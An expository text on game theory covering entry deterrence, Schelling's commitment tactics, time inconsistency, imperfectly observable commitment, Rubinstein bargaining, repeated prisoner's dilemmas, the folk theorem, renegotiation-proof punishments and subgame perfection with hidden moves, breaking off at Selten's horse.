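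Suppose each unit of capacity costs 3 to build and nothing to use, and the price is again 12 minus total output. If the store builds nothing until a newcomer arrives, both firms face a cost of 3 per unit. Each produces 3, and the newcomer earns 9 before the cost of opening. If the store has already built 5 units of capacity, it does best to use all of them. The newcomer then produces 2 and earns only 4 before the cost of opening. A newcomer with an opening cost of 5 would therefore enter only if the store had not built in advance.

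Michael Spence argued in 1977 that established firms keep capacity idle to deter entry. Dixit (1980), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, examined what the established firm would do after entry. According to the course notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, Spence's result came from an equilibrium that was not subgame-perfect. In the example, suppose that opening costs only 2, so the newcomer can profit if the store produces 5 units. The store might build 7 units, use 6 while it has the market to itself, and threaten to use all 7 if anyone enters. The newcomer would lose 1 if the store carried out this threat. But once the newcomer had entered, the store would still do best by producing 5, so the two extra units would not deter entry.

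This argument assumes that a firm wants to produce less when its rival produces more. If it wants to produce more instead, the store might bring idle capacity into use after entry, so Spence's idea can work. The tactic does not seem common. In a sample of thirty-eight chemical industries, established firms rarely built excess capacity to keep rivals out.

### Bridges, agents and contracts

An army that burns the bridge behind it removes the option to retreat. The enemy must find this out while it can still decide not to attack, because otherwise the army has given up its escape route for nothing. Schelling gives the example of a person who visibly carries explosives that would inevitably go off in an assault. Such a person may deter attackers better than someone who controls the explosives, since attackers might hope that someone with control would choose not to set them off.

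Delegation leaves the option in place but gives the decision to someone else. Schelling describes a buyer's agent whom the directors have authorised to pay \$16,000 and no more. If the directors cannot meet again for months and the seller knows it, the seller can only accept or refuse the offer. An agent may also have different incentives from the person it represents. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a driver can because it has to consider future claims, so reputation can take the place of a formal commitment. In the entry game, the store could hire a manager who earns a bonus for fighting newcomers and bears none of the losses. This works only if the newcomer knows about the bonus and the owner cannot overrule the manager or change the terms after entry.

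Contracts have the same problem. In another of Schelling's examples, a buyer values a house at \$20,000 and bets a third party \$5,000 that he will not pay more than \$16,000 for it. At any higher price, the purchase would gain him less than \$4,000 and cost him the bet, so the seller has to accept \$16,000. But the seller can then offer the third party, who will collect nothing if the house sells for \$16,000, a small sum to cancel the bet. The store's penalty contract has the same weakness. After entry, a fight gives both the store and the third party 0. If the third party waives the penalty in return for 1, the store can accommodate and both end up with 1. A newcomer who expects this will enter. The contract therefore works only if the third party is hard to reach or has a reason never to renegotiate.

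Commitments are often only partial. Schelling describes union leaders who persuade their members that the company can afford \$2 an hour, so that the leaders might lose their jobs if they accepted \$1.60. *Commitment Tactics* (2009) uses this example to illustrate partial commitments, which a bargainer can revoke at a cost. In the entry game, a revocable commitment works if revoking it costs the store more than 2.

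The target of a threat can also commit. A police officer who writes a car's number on an unerasable, numbered ticket before speaking to the driver can no longer let the driver off, so the driver gains nothing by threatening. Schelling mentions that instructors at Yale could not change a grade once it was on record. In the entry game, a newcomer who irrevocably opens a shop before the store signs anything is safe, because it is then too late for the store to deter entry.

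### Threats that leave something to chance

Some threats are so destructive that nobody would believe they would be carried out. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling proposed threatening a risk of disaster instead of certain disaster. The threatener starts a process that may end in disaster, and does not fully control whether it does.

Suppose the store can set up an arrangement that starts a price war with probability *q* if anyone enters, and otherwise leaves the market at peace. As before, any *q* above 1/2 keeps the newcomer out. If *q* is 0.6 and the newcomer enters by mistake, the store still expects 0.8, compared with 0 if a price war were certain. A smaller risk is enough when the harm is larger, so a risk of just over 1 in 102 keeps out the newcomer who would lose 100 in a price war. The store must still be unable to call off the war once it has started.

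Randomizing can also protect the player who moves first. In matching pennies, a player who visibly commits to heads always loses, but one who commits to tossing a fair coin does as well as in the simultaneous game. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, showed that in a finite two-player game, a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

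### Promises that lapse

A government may make a promise that it sincerely thinks best and later have good reason to break it. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, called such plans inconsistent, and economists now call the problem time inconsistency. Patents are an example. A government that wants inventions should promise inventors a temporary monopoly, but once an invention exists, the public would gain if everyone could copy it. Inventors who expect the government to allow copying will invent less.

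Their best-known example concerns inflation. Suppose unemployment is 5 per cent when inflation is what people expected, and falls by one point for each point of unexpected inflation. The government wants to minimise the square of the inflation rate plus the square of the unemployment rate, and the public agrees with this aim. If people expect inflation of *e*, the government does best by choosing

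(5 + *e*)/2.

Suppose the government promises zero inflation and people believe it. Keeping the promise gives a total of 0 + 25 = 25. But once people have agreed their wages, the government can choose inflation of 2.5 per cent, which brings unemployment down to 2.5 per cent and the total to 12.5. People who understand this will not believe the promise. The government will fulfil their expectation only if they expect 5 per cent, since (5 + 5)/2 = 5. Unemployment is then still 5 per cent and the total is 50, twice as bad as if the government could not break its promise.

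The government in this example fails because people have already formed their expectations when it chooses inflation, and it can no longer influence them. This happens even though the government is not short-sighted and is not at odds with its citizens. *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), a background paper for their Nobel prize, notes that one of their solutions is close to Selten's subgame-perfect equilibrium. Kydland and Prescott had set out to show that governments could plan an economy with the mathematics engineers use to steer a system, and at first they considered the inconsistency a minor problem. They eventually recommended fixed rules that are hard to change.

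According to the prize paper, this research led to the central-bank reforms of the early 1990s, which arguably helped to keep inflation low. However, a rule that prevents a government from breaking its promise may also prevent it from doing something useful in a crisis. The inflation example does not show this drawback because it contains no surprises, so the government loses nothing by giving up its freedom to respond.

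### What if the other player might not see it?

A commitment also has to be visible, and Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a slight chance of error could destroy its value. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example, which resembles the duopoly with only two outputs for each firm. With the leader's payoff first:

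| | Follower: low output | Follower: normal output |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: high output** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader: normal output** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the firms choose simultaneously, normal output is better for the leader whatever the follower does, and both get 4. If the follower sees the leader's choice, the leader produces high output, the follower responds with low output, and the leader gets 5.

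Now suppose the follower receives a report of the leader's choice that is correct 99 per cent of the time. In equilibrium, the leader cannot choose high output for certain. The follower would know that choice in advance, so it would dismiss any report of normal output as an error and produce low output anyway. The leader could then switch to normal output and get 6. The only pure equilibrium is for both to choose normal output, as if the follower had seen nothing.

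The argument applies to the store's contract only if signing costs something. A newcomer who is certain that the store has signed will ignore a mistaken report that it has not. The store could then save the fee *k* by not signing. If *k* is zero, not signing saves nothing, and signing can still be part of a pure equilibrium.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring mixed strategies. In one equilibrium of the example, the leader chooses high output with probability 0.99. Because the leader sometimes chooses normal output, a report of normal output is as likely to be true as false, rather than certain to be false, and the follower is indifferent. The follower always produces low output after a report of high output, and does so about 49 per cent of the time after a report of normal output. These probabilities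 make the leader indifferent too, with an expected payoff of about 4.99. Van Damme and Hurkens showed that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the original outcome when the noise is small. In Turocy's calculations, the equilibrium with a high probability of commitment exists as long as the report is at least 75 per cent accurate.

This reply makes commitment possible again but doesn't guarantee it, because the equilibrium in which both choose normal output remains. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested which equilibrium people reach. In their experiment, 120 students played a similar game for five rounds, with a new partner each time. The leader sealed a choice in an envelope, and the follower saw a report on the outside that was wrong 1 or 10 per cent of the time. In a third group, the follower saw the leader's choice directly. With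 1 per cent noise, 19 of the 20 leaders chose high output in the fifth round. With 10 per cent noise, only 7 of 20 did so in the first round, but 14 did in the fifth. In an extra session of ten rounds, 9 of 11 leaders did so at the end.

Followers usually acted as if the report were accurate, choosing normal output only 16 of the 212 times they saw a report of high output. This is strong evidence against the pure equilibrium as a prediction for experienced players. It is weaker evidence for the mixed equilibrium, because followers saw too few reports of normal output to show whether they were randomising as the theory requires or simply trusting the reports.

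A cost of observing the leader's choice can remove the value of commitment, just as noise can. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, if the follower must pay even a small amount to observe the choice, the leader's equilibrium payoff is the same as if nobody could observe it. A follower who is sure of the leader's choice won't pay to check it, which the leader can exploit. The result assumes full rationality, and commitment regains its value if players make mistakes of a certain kind. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, also finds a mixed equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment when the follower can choose how precise a report to buy.

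At the other extreme, players can read one another's entire plans. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then acts. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The programs then cooperate, and each player gets 6 with the payoffs used earlier. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change. Neither player can swap programs after reading the other's, so the commitment to cooperate is visible and irrevocable. However, two programs that behave identically will defect against each other if their text differs by even one character.

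## Bargaining and repeated play

If a bargainer cannot commit to a demand, the other side needs a reason to accept it. In the ultimatum game, Player 1 proposes a division of a pie and Player 2 accepts or rejects it. If Player 2 rejects, both get nothing.

Any division can be the outcome of a Nash equilibrium. Suppose Player 2 plans to accept 40 per cent or more and reject anything less. Player 1 then does best by offering exactly 40 per cent, and Player 2 does best by accepting. The same argument works for any other percentage. In another Nash equilibrium, Player 1 demands everything and Player 2 plans to reject every offer, so the players never agree.

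Subgame perfection removes nearly all of these equilibria. Each offer starts a subgame in which only Player 2 moves, and Player 2 must accept any positive share because it is better than nothing. If the pie consists of ten coins, Player 2 may accept or reject an offer of zero, since both give the same payoff. Player 1 keeps all ten coins if Player 2 would accept zero, and nine if Player 2 would reject it. If the pie is perfectly divisible, Player 1 keeps everything, because if Player 2 rejected zero, Player 1 would have no best offer, as in van Damme's example.

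People in experiments usually offer much more than the subgame-perfect equilibrium predicts. Osborne and Rubinstein (2005), in *Modeling Bargaining*, attribute the gap to the model's payoffs rather than the equilibrium concept. The model assumes that players care only about their share and perhaps when they get it, but many people value fairness, and many would reject a low offer as an insult.

The power to make the only offer can also hurt the player who has it. In a game that Slantchev analyses, Player 2 first decides how much effort to put into producing the pie. Suppose a small effort costs 1 and produces a pie of 4, while a large effort costs 2 and produces a pie of 10. Player 1 will take the whole pie in either case, so Player 2 makes the small effort. Both would be better off if Player 2 made the large effort and received a share of 3, but Player 1 would break any promise to share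 once the pie existed.

### Adding rounds

Now suppose that Player 2 can reject the first offer and make a counteroffer, which Player 1 must take or leave. A share received one round later is worth only *d* times as much, where the discount factor *d* is between 0 and 1. In the last round Player 2 would take everything, which is worth *d* in the first round. Player 1 therefore offers Player 2 a share of *d* at the start and keeps 1 − *d*.

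With three rounds, Player 1 makes the last offer as well as the first. If Player 2 rejects the first offer, a two-round game follows in which Player 2 is the proposer and keeps 1 − *d*. Player 1 therefore offers *d*(1 − *d*) and keeps the rest. In general, the first proposer keeps 1 minus *d* times what the proposer would keep in a game one round shorter. With *d* = 0.9, this gives:

| Rounds allowed | First proposer's share |
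|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 11 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 0.524 |
| 51 | 0.529 |

In a short game, the player who makes the last offer gets almost the whole pie. Osborne and Rubinstein show that without discounting, that player gets all of it, however many rounds there are. With discounting, the last round matters less the further away it is, and the shares settle near 0.526.

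### Offers without end

Most negotiations have no fixed last round. In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein, building on work by Ingolf Ståhl, analysed a game in which two players alternate offers until one accepts. Slantchev notes that the model assumes only that nothing forces the players to stop at a particular time while both would rather continue, not that they live forever.

Any division is still a Nash outcome. In *Binding Agreements I*, Ray (2006) describes an equilibrium in which both players always propose the same division and reject anything worse for themselves. Suppose this division gives Player 2 half. If Player 1 offers 0.48, Player 2 plans to reject it and get 0.5 in the next round. With *d* = 0.9, that half is worth only 0.45 now, so Player 2 would do better to accept, and the threat to hold out for half is not credible.

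Rubinstein proved that the game has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium. Slantchev calls Rubinstein's proof extremely complicated and prefers the one in Shaked and Sutton's *Involuntary Unemployment as a Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1984), a paper about firms that can switch between rival workers. Shaked and Sutton's proof considers all the subgame-perfect equilibria at once. Let *M* be the most that the proposer can get in any of them, and *m* the least. With a common discount factor, *M* and *m* are each the same for both players.

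- A responder who rejects an offer becomes the proposer in the next round and gets at most *M*, which is worth *dM* now. The responder must therefore accept anything above *dM*, so the proposer can always get at least 1 − *dM*. Hence *m* ≥ 1 − *dM*.
- A responder who rejects an offer gets at least *m* in the next round, worth *dm* now. The two players' payoffs cannot add up to more than 1, so the proposer gets at most 1 − *dm*. Hence *M* ≤ 1 − *dm*.

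Substituting each inequality into the other gives *m* ≥ 1/(1 + *d*) and *M* ≤ 1/(1 + *d*). Since *m* cannot be larger than *M*, both must equal 1/(1 + *d*).

When *d* = 0.9, the bounds converge to 1/1.9, or about 0.526. The proposer cannot get more than 1, so *m* is at least 0.1. *M* is then at most 0.91, *m* is at least 0.181, and so on. The bounds 1, 0.1, 0.91 and 0.181 are the proposer's shares in the games with one, two, three and four rounds.

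The responder gets *d*/(1 + *d*), about 0.474, which equals the value of becoming the proposer one round later. The shares add up to 1, so the players agree immediately. If the proposer demanded more, the responder would reject the offer, and the proposer would get the responder's share one round later, worth about 0.426 after discounting.

The proposer's advantage disappears as the players become more patient or exchange offers faster. At *d* = 0.99 the proposer gets only 0.5025.

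If the players have different discount factors, *d*₁ and *d*₂, let *x* be Player 1's share when Player 1 proposes and *y* be Player 2's share when Player 2 proposes. Each proposer leaves the responder just willing to accept, so 1 − *x* = *d*₂*y* and 1 − *y* = *d*₁*x*. Solving these gives

*x* = (1 − *d*₂)/(1 − *d*₁*d*₂).

If *d*₁ is 0.9 and *d*₂ is 0.8, Player 1 gets 0.714 when proposing first and 0.643 when Player 2 proposes first. Player 1, the more patient player, gets more than half in both cases.

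These formulas treat a player's payoff as proportional to the share. Suppose Player 2's payoff is instead the square root of the share, so each extra slice adds less than the one before. A result that Osborne and Rubinstein set as an exercise implies that, with a common discount factor close to 1, the division approaches the one that maximises the product of the two payoffs. In this example, that division gives Player 1 two thirds. Nash had earlier derived the same rule from a list of properties that a reasonable agreement should have, without modelling any offers.

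### What the unique division depends on

The result requires players to be impatient. Osborne and Rubinstein consider a game in which only Player 1 makes offers, with no deadline and no discounting. Player 2 can then insist on any share, because she loses nothing by waiting, and every division is the outcome of some subgame-perfect equilibrium. In another equilibrium the players never agree, because Player 1 demands the whole pie in every round and Player 2 refuses. Player 1 gains nothing by making a different offer, because both players would treat it as a sign of weakness, and from then on Player 2 would insist on the whole pie and Player 1 would offer it. If the players discount the future even slightly, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium gives Player 1 everything.

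Uniqueness also requires that there be only two players. Ray explains a construction by Maria Herrero and Avner Shaked for three or more, where the first player to reject an offer makes the next one. Suppose three players expect Player 1 to propose keeping the whole pie and the others to agree. If Player 1 offers a different division, the other two share at most the whole pie, so at least one of them gets no more than half. Under the plan, that player rejects the offer and gets the whole pie in the next round, which is worth more than the offer if the discount factor *d* is above 1/2. Player 1 therefore gets nothing by offering a different division, and a player who rejects an offer when the plan calls for acceptance is punished the same way. Since any player can take the place of Player 1, the game has many subgame-perfect equilibria. The construction fails with two players because Player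 1 could offer the only responder almost the whole pie, which is worth more than the whole pie a round later.

The outcome also depends on what happens between offers. In Rubinstein's model, the players get nothing until they agree. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, had them play a game in each period of disagreement and found that the model could then have several subgame-perfect equilibria. However, letting the players walk away may not change the outcome. If each player could leave for a payoff of 0.4 while *d* is 0.9, both would still do better by continuing, so the threat to leave would not be credible and the division would stay the same.

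### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In a repeated game, players face the same game, called the stage game, in every period and see what everyone did before. Suppose two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma forever. In each period, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The discount factor *d* can reflect impatience or the chance that the game continues.

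Always defecting is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, since neither player can improve on it alone. But the players can also cooperate until somebody defects and then defect forever. Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − *d*). Defecting gives 5 now and 1 in every later period, worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*) in total. Cooperating is at least as good when

3 ≥ 5(1 − *d*) + *d*,

which means *d* ≥ 1/2. The punishment is also credible. Once both players expect permanent defection, a player who cooperates gets 0 instead of 1 and does not change what happens later. By the one-deviation principle, these checks are enough to show that the strategies are subgame-perfect.

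The punishment can be temporary, though shorter punishments require more patience. The players can defect for two periods after any defection and then cooperate again, restarting the two periods if anyone cooperates too early. A defector gains 2 now and then loses 2 in each of the next two periods, so this works when *d* + *d*² ≥ 1, which means *d* is at least about 0.62.

Tit-for-tat is a better-known strategy. It cooperates in the first period and then copies whatever the other player did in the previous one. Two players who use it are in a Nash equilibrium if *d* is at least 2/3, but with these payoffs they are never in a subgame-perfect one. There are four possible situations after the first period, and in each a player can follow tit-for-tat or depart from it once:

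| Previous period | Tit-for-tat's move | Payoffs from following it | Payoffs from departing once | Following is best if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Cooperate | 3, 3, 3, 3, … | 5, 0, 5, 0, … | *d* ≥ 2/3 |
| Only the other player defected | Defect | 5, 0, 5, 0, … | 3, 3, 3, 3, … | *d* ≤ 2/3 |
| Only this player defected | Cooperate | 0, 5, 0, 5, … | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | *d* ≥ 1/4 |
| Both defected | Defect | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 0, 5, 0, 5, … | *d* ≤ 1/4 |

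Players will cooperate under tit-for-tat only if the discount factor *d* is at least 2/3, but they will keep defecting after both have defected only if *d* is at most 1/4, so no discount factor meets both conditions. If *d* is at least 2/3, either player could do better after mutual defection by starting a series of alternating defections. Unless *d* is exactly 2/3, these players would also do better to forgive a single defection than to retaliate, because forgiving it would restore cooperation.

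With other payoffs, all four conditions can hold at a single value of *d*. When the payoffs are 6, 1, 7 and 0, that value is exactly 1/6. Game Theory 101's *Tit-for-Tat Isn't Subgame Perfect* calls this kind of coincidence "an unrealistic knife-edge condition". Kalai, Samet and Stanford, in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, found the same sensitivity in all but the trivial equilibria of this reactive type, and concluded that it appears to rule them out as reasonable solutions. The objection concerns tit-for-tat's threats, and does not show that the strategy does badly against the opponents a player is likely to meet.

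### The folk theorem

Patient players can sustain many patterns of play besides cooperation. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold them to in the stage game when they respond as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1, because someone who always defects gets at least that much. By the folk theorem, if players are patient enough, any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives every player more than their minmax payoff is the outcome of a Nash equilibrium. The theorem got its name because game theorists knew the result before anyone published it.

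In the simplest proof of the folk theorem, players threaten to hold any deviator to the minmax payoff forever. This threat may not be credible, since punishing can hurt the punisher. James Friedman avoided this problem in 1971 by having the players switch permanently to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, such as mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. This threat is credible, but it can support only payoffs that are better for every player than those of that equilibrium.

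Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, asked whether subgame-perfect equilibria could support the rest. One of their examples has these payoffs, if we call the two moves rest and fight:

| | Rest | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| **Rest** | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| **Fight** | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Resting is better whatever the other player does. A player can hold the other to 0 by fighting, but fighting hurts the punisher more than the victim, since the punisher gets −2. To make the punisher go through with it, the plan could include threats to punish any failure to punish, then any failure to punish that failure, and so on. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and separately Rubinstein, had shown that such a chain works if players do not discount the future. In this example, each threat has to be more severe than the one before, but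 with discounting, lengthening a punishment cannot make it arbitrarily severe, because distant periods hardly count.

In Fudenberg and Maskin's solution for two players, the players punish each other simultaneously, and the punishment restarts if either stops early. Suppose the players follow a public lottery in which both rest with probability 3/4 and both fight with probability 1/4, so that each gets 1/2 on average. If either deviates, both must fight in the next period and then return to the lottery.

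Let *d* be 0.9, so that the current period has a weight of 0.1 in a player's average payoff and the future has a weight of 0.9. When the lottery result is "fight", a player who obeys averages 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.35. A player who rests instead gets 0 now but must fight in the next period, and averages 0.35 from that period on. So disobeying averages 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.315, less than the 0.35 from obeying. The same comparison applies to a player who refuses to fight during the punishment. When the result is "rest", nobody gains by fighting. The strategies therefore form a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which the players fight a quarter of the time, although both would rather rest.

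In a 1988 paper, Dilip Abreu showed that when players discount the future, a plan needs only one intended path and one punishment for each player, the worst subgame-perfect equilibrium for that player. Anyone who deviates at any point triggers their own punishment. A punisher who shirks is punished next, and an offender who resists restarts their own punishment.

With three or more players, mutual punishment may be impossible, and the theorem can fail. In another of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, three players each choose one of two options, and all get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other. But one player can always get an expected payoff of at least 1/4 in the current period by changing their choice. If *a* is the lowest average payoff in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, deterring that player requires (1 −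 *d*)/4 + *da* ≤ *a*, so *a* must be at least 1/4. The theorem fails here because the players always get the same payoff, so no plan can punish one without punishing them all.

Fudenberg and Maskin therefore added the condition that the players' payoffs can vary independently. The other players can then hold a deviator to the minmax payoff for a while and afterwards receive slightly more than if they had refused to take part in the punishment. With this condition, the folk theorem holds for subgame-perfect equilibria with any number of players.

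The strategies in these proofs may depend on the exact discount factor, which players rarely know. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) requires the same strategies to be an equilibrium at every sufficiently high discount factor. A version of the folk theorem still holds if everyone sees everyone else's actions. But if each player sees only a private, independently noisy signal of what the others did, players in the prisoner's dilemma must defect in every period.

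### When the number of periods is fixed

If both players know that the prisoner's dilemma will end after a hundred periods, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is to defect in all of them. In the last period, defecting can't affect later play, so both defect. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Repeated Games* shows that the period before is then another prisoner's dilemma, because the payoffs from earlier periods and from the last one only add constants. Both players therefore defect there too, and the argument continues back to the first period. It applies to any finite number of periods and any stage game with a single Nash equilibrium. If there is no last period, however, a discount factor of 1/2 is enough to sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

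A stage game with several equilibria can avoid this. Slantchev's example is a game that two players play twice:

| | C | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | 5, 5 | 0, 0 | 0, 6 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 3 |
| **A** | 6, 0 | 3, 4 | 0, 0 |

The stage game has two pure equilibria, (B, A) and (A, B). In a mixed equilibrium, each player chooses A with probability 3/7 and B with probability 4/7, and each has an expected payoff of 12/7, or about 1.71. The players would like to get 5 each from (C, C), but that is not an equilibrium, because either could switch to A and get 6.

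In the first period of the repeated game, however, they can play (C, C). If both do so, they play (B, A) in the second period, and otherwise they play the mixed equilibrium. The row player gains 1 by cheating but then gets 12/7 instead of 4. The column player also gains 1, but then gets 12/7 instead of 3, so the plan works if

*d*(3 − 12/7) ≥ 1,

or *d* ≥ 7/9. The second period is always an equilibrium of the stage game, so the threat is credible in Selten's sense. Fudenberg and Maskin point to a result by Jean-Pierre Benoît and Vijay Krishna, published in 1985, that long but finite repetition of games with several equilibria can produce something like the folk theorem.

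### Do too many equilibria survive?

Subgame perfection picks one division out of infinitely many in Rubinstein's bargaining game, but in a repeated game it can rule out very little. Rasmusen (1992) argues that it puts almost no restriction on the behaviour an observer of such a game would see. It permits permanent cooperation, permanent defection and fighting a quarter of the time, so it does not predict much.

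The theory still makes some predictions. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's current payoff by at least 1. It can raise later payoffs by at most 4 per period, from the 1 that a player can always secure to the highest possible payoff of 5. If *d* is below 1/5, those gains are worth less than 1 in total, and nobody ever cooperates. The theory therefore implies that cooperation should become harder as players grow less patient or less likely to meet again, and it gives thresholds that experimenters can test. It does not predict which equilibrium players will reach above a threshold. For that, an analyst needs to know something else about the players, such as their customs or what they agreed beforehand.

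Economists often assume that players will settle on an equilibrium only if no other equilibrium is better for both of them. This seems to require them to discuss their plans before the game starts, which raises the question of what happens if they can talk again later.

### Renegotiating a punishment

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, object that some punishments are credible only if the players cannot reconsider them together. After a defection in the prisoner's dilemma, permanent punishment gives each player 1 per period, when cooperation would give each 3. Neither player can gain by abandoning the punishment alone, so the punishment is subgame perfect. But the victim could suggest that they cooperate again, and both would gain. A player who expects this has less reason to fear defecting.

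Slantchev's two-period game has the same weakness. After someone has cheated, the mixed equilibrium gives each player 12/7, but both do better under (B, A), which gives them 4 and 3. If the players would always switch to one of the two pure equilibria, a cheat could lose at most 1 in the second period (4 minus 3). Cheating also gains 1, but a period earlier, so the players can no longer sustain (C, C) for any *d* below 1.

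Farrell and Maskin call a subgame-perfect equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its possible continuations is better for both players than another. Permanent punishment fails this test because its continuations include both "cooperate forever" and "defect forever", and both players prefer the first. But the prisoner's dilemma also allows a punishment that benefits the victim. After a lone defection, the offender cooperates for one period while the victim defects, and then both return to cooperation. The victim gets 5 instead of 3 in that period, so has no reason to skip the punishment.

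A player who defects gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next period, so the threat of punishment deters defection if 3*d* ≥ 2, or *d* ≥ 2/3. The offender must also be willing to accept the punishment. Accepting it gives 0 now and 3 per period afterwards. Resisting gives 1 now and postpones the same punishment, so the offender does better to accept if *d* is above 1/3. Punishing for two periods would lower the minimum *d* to about 0.58. The plan resembles tit-for-tat, except that the offender does not answer the victim's retaliation with another defection.

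In *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, a short reply also published in 1989, Farrell and Maskin credit van Damme with earlier observations about the prisoner's dilemma and generalise them. In their main paper, they show that renegotiation-proof punishments let sufficiently patient players sustain every payoff combination in the folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma. Günther (2017), in *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, corrected a mistaken step in the proof of their general theorem and confirmed that their conditions are sufficient.

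In other games, cooperation is harder to sustain because it may be impossible to hurt the offender without also hurting the victim. Farrell and Maskin consider two firms that share a monopoly profit. If the firms compete by choosing quantities, patient firms can sustain the agreement as long as each gets more than one ninth of the profit. If they compete by choosing prices, each needs almost a third. In a version of stone-scissors-paper where the winner gets 1 and both players get 0 after a tie, renegotiation rules out cooperation. The players could get 1/2 each by taking turns to win, but the only renegotiation-proof payoff is the 1/3 each would get from playing the game once. However the victim tries to punish the offender, the offender can respond in a way that earns at least as much as the victim gets.

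In *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Evans and Maskin (1989) proved that in almost every finite two-player game, sufficiently patient players have a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium that cannot be improved on for both players at once.

The weak test compares an equilibrium only with its own continuations, so "always defect" passes it. Farrell and Maskin also propose a stronger test, which rejects an equilibrium if any of its continuations is worse for both players than some other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. In some games, no equilibrium passes the stronger test. Both tests assume that players can reach a new agreement as easily after a defection as before. But a victim who no longer trusts the offender may reject an offer to resume cooperation, so the original punishment can still work.

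## Hidden moves and the limits of subgame perfection

When players cannot see some of the earlier moves, a game may have no subgame except itself. Every Nash equilibrium is then subgame perfect, so subgame perfection can allow empty threats like the store's. In a small example from Slantchev, Player 1 can stop, which ends the game, or choose U or M. If Player 1 does not stop, Player 2 chooses L or R without knowing whether Player 1 chose U or M.

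```
Player 1
 ├── stops ────────── 1, 3
 ├── U ── Player 2
 │         ├── L ── 2, 1
 │         └── R ── 0, 0
 └── M ── Player 2
           ├── L ── 0, 2
           └── R ── 0, 1
```

L gives Player 2 one more than R, whether Player 1 chose U or M. Player 2 should therefore choose L, and a Player 1 who foresees this should choose U and get 2. But (stop, R) is also a Nash equilibrium. Player 1 stops because U and M would both give 0 against R. Player 2 then gets 3 whatever the plan was, just as a store that nobody challenges gets 5.

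In the entry game, Selten's definition rules out the store's threat because the store's decision starts a subgame. Here, Player 2's two nodes share an information set, so neither starts a subgame. The only subgame is the whole game, so the Nash equilibrium (stop, R) is subgame-perfect.

### Redrawing the tree

Now let Player 1 make the same choice in two steps, first stopping or going on, and then, after going on, choosing U or M. Player 2 still sees only that Player 1 has gone on. Player 1's second step starts a subgame, which amounts to a simultaneous game:

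| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **M** | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |

L is better for Player 2 in both rows, and U is Player 1's only best response to L, so (U, L) is the only equilibrium of the subgame. Subgame perfection therefore rules out Player 2's threat to play R, and Player 1 goes on, getting 2 instead of the 1 from stopping.

The two trees offer the players the same options and have the same reduced table. Selten held that trees with the same table can be different games, because the table loses information. Here it is hard to see what information is lost, since Player 2 learns the same thing at the same point in both trees. Hillas and Kohlberg agree with von Neumann, who thought that rational players need only the table. Whichever view is right, (stop, R) passes Selten's test in the one-step tree only because that tree has no subgame smaller than the whole game.

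Splitting every choice into smaller steps would not always help. Following a suggestion by Hillas and Kohlberg, suppose a coin toss that only Player 1 sees decides whether U and M keep their payoffs or swap them. L is still better for Player 2 at every node. But Player 2's information set now contains nodes from both results of the toss, so the part of the tree after either result includes only some of those nodes and is not a subgame. Even if Player 1 chooses in two steps, the whole game is the only subgame, and Player 1 may again stop for fear that Player 2 will choose R.

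### Trembling hands

Selten proposed a stricter test in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*. His best-known example is a three-player game called Selten's horse, after the shape of its game tree. Player 1 can drop or pass. If Player 1 passes, Player 2 can drop or pass. If either of them drops, Player 3 chooses left or right without knowing who dropped.

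```
Player 1
 ├── drops ─── Player 3
 │              ├── left ─── 3, 2, 2
 │              └── right ── 0, 0, 0
 └── passes ── Player 2
                ├── drops ─── Player 3
                │              ├── left ─── 4, 4, 0
                │              └── right ── 0, 0, 1
                └── passes ─────────────── 1, 1, 1
```

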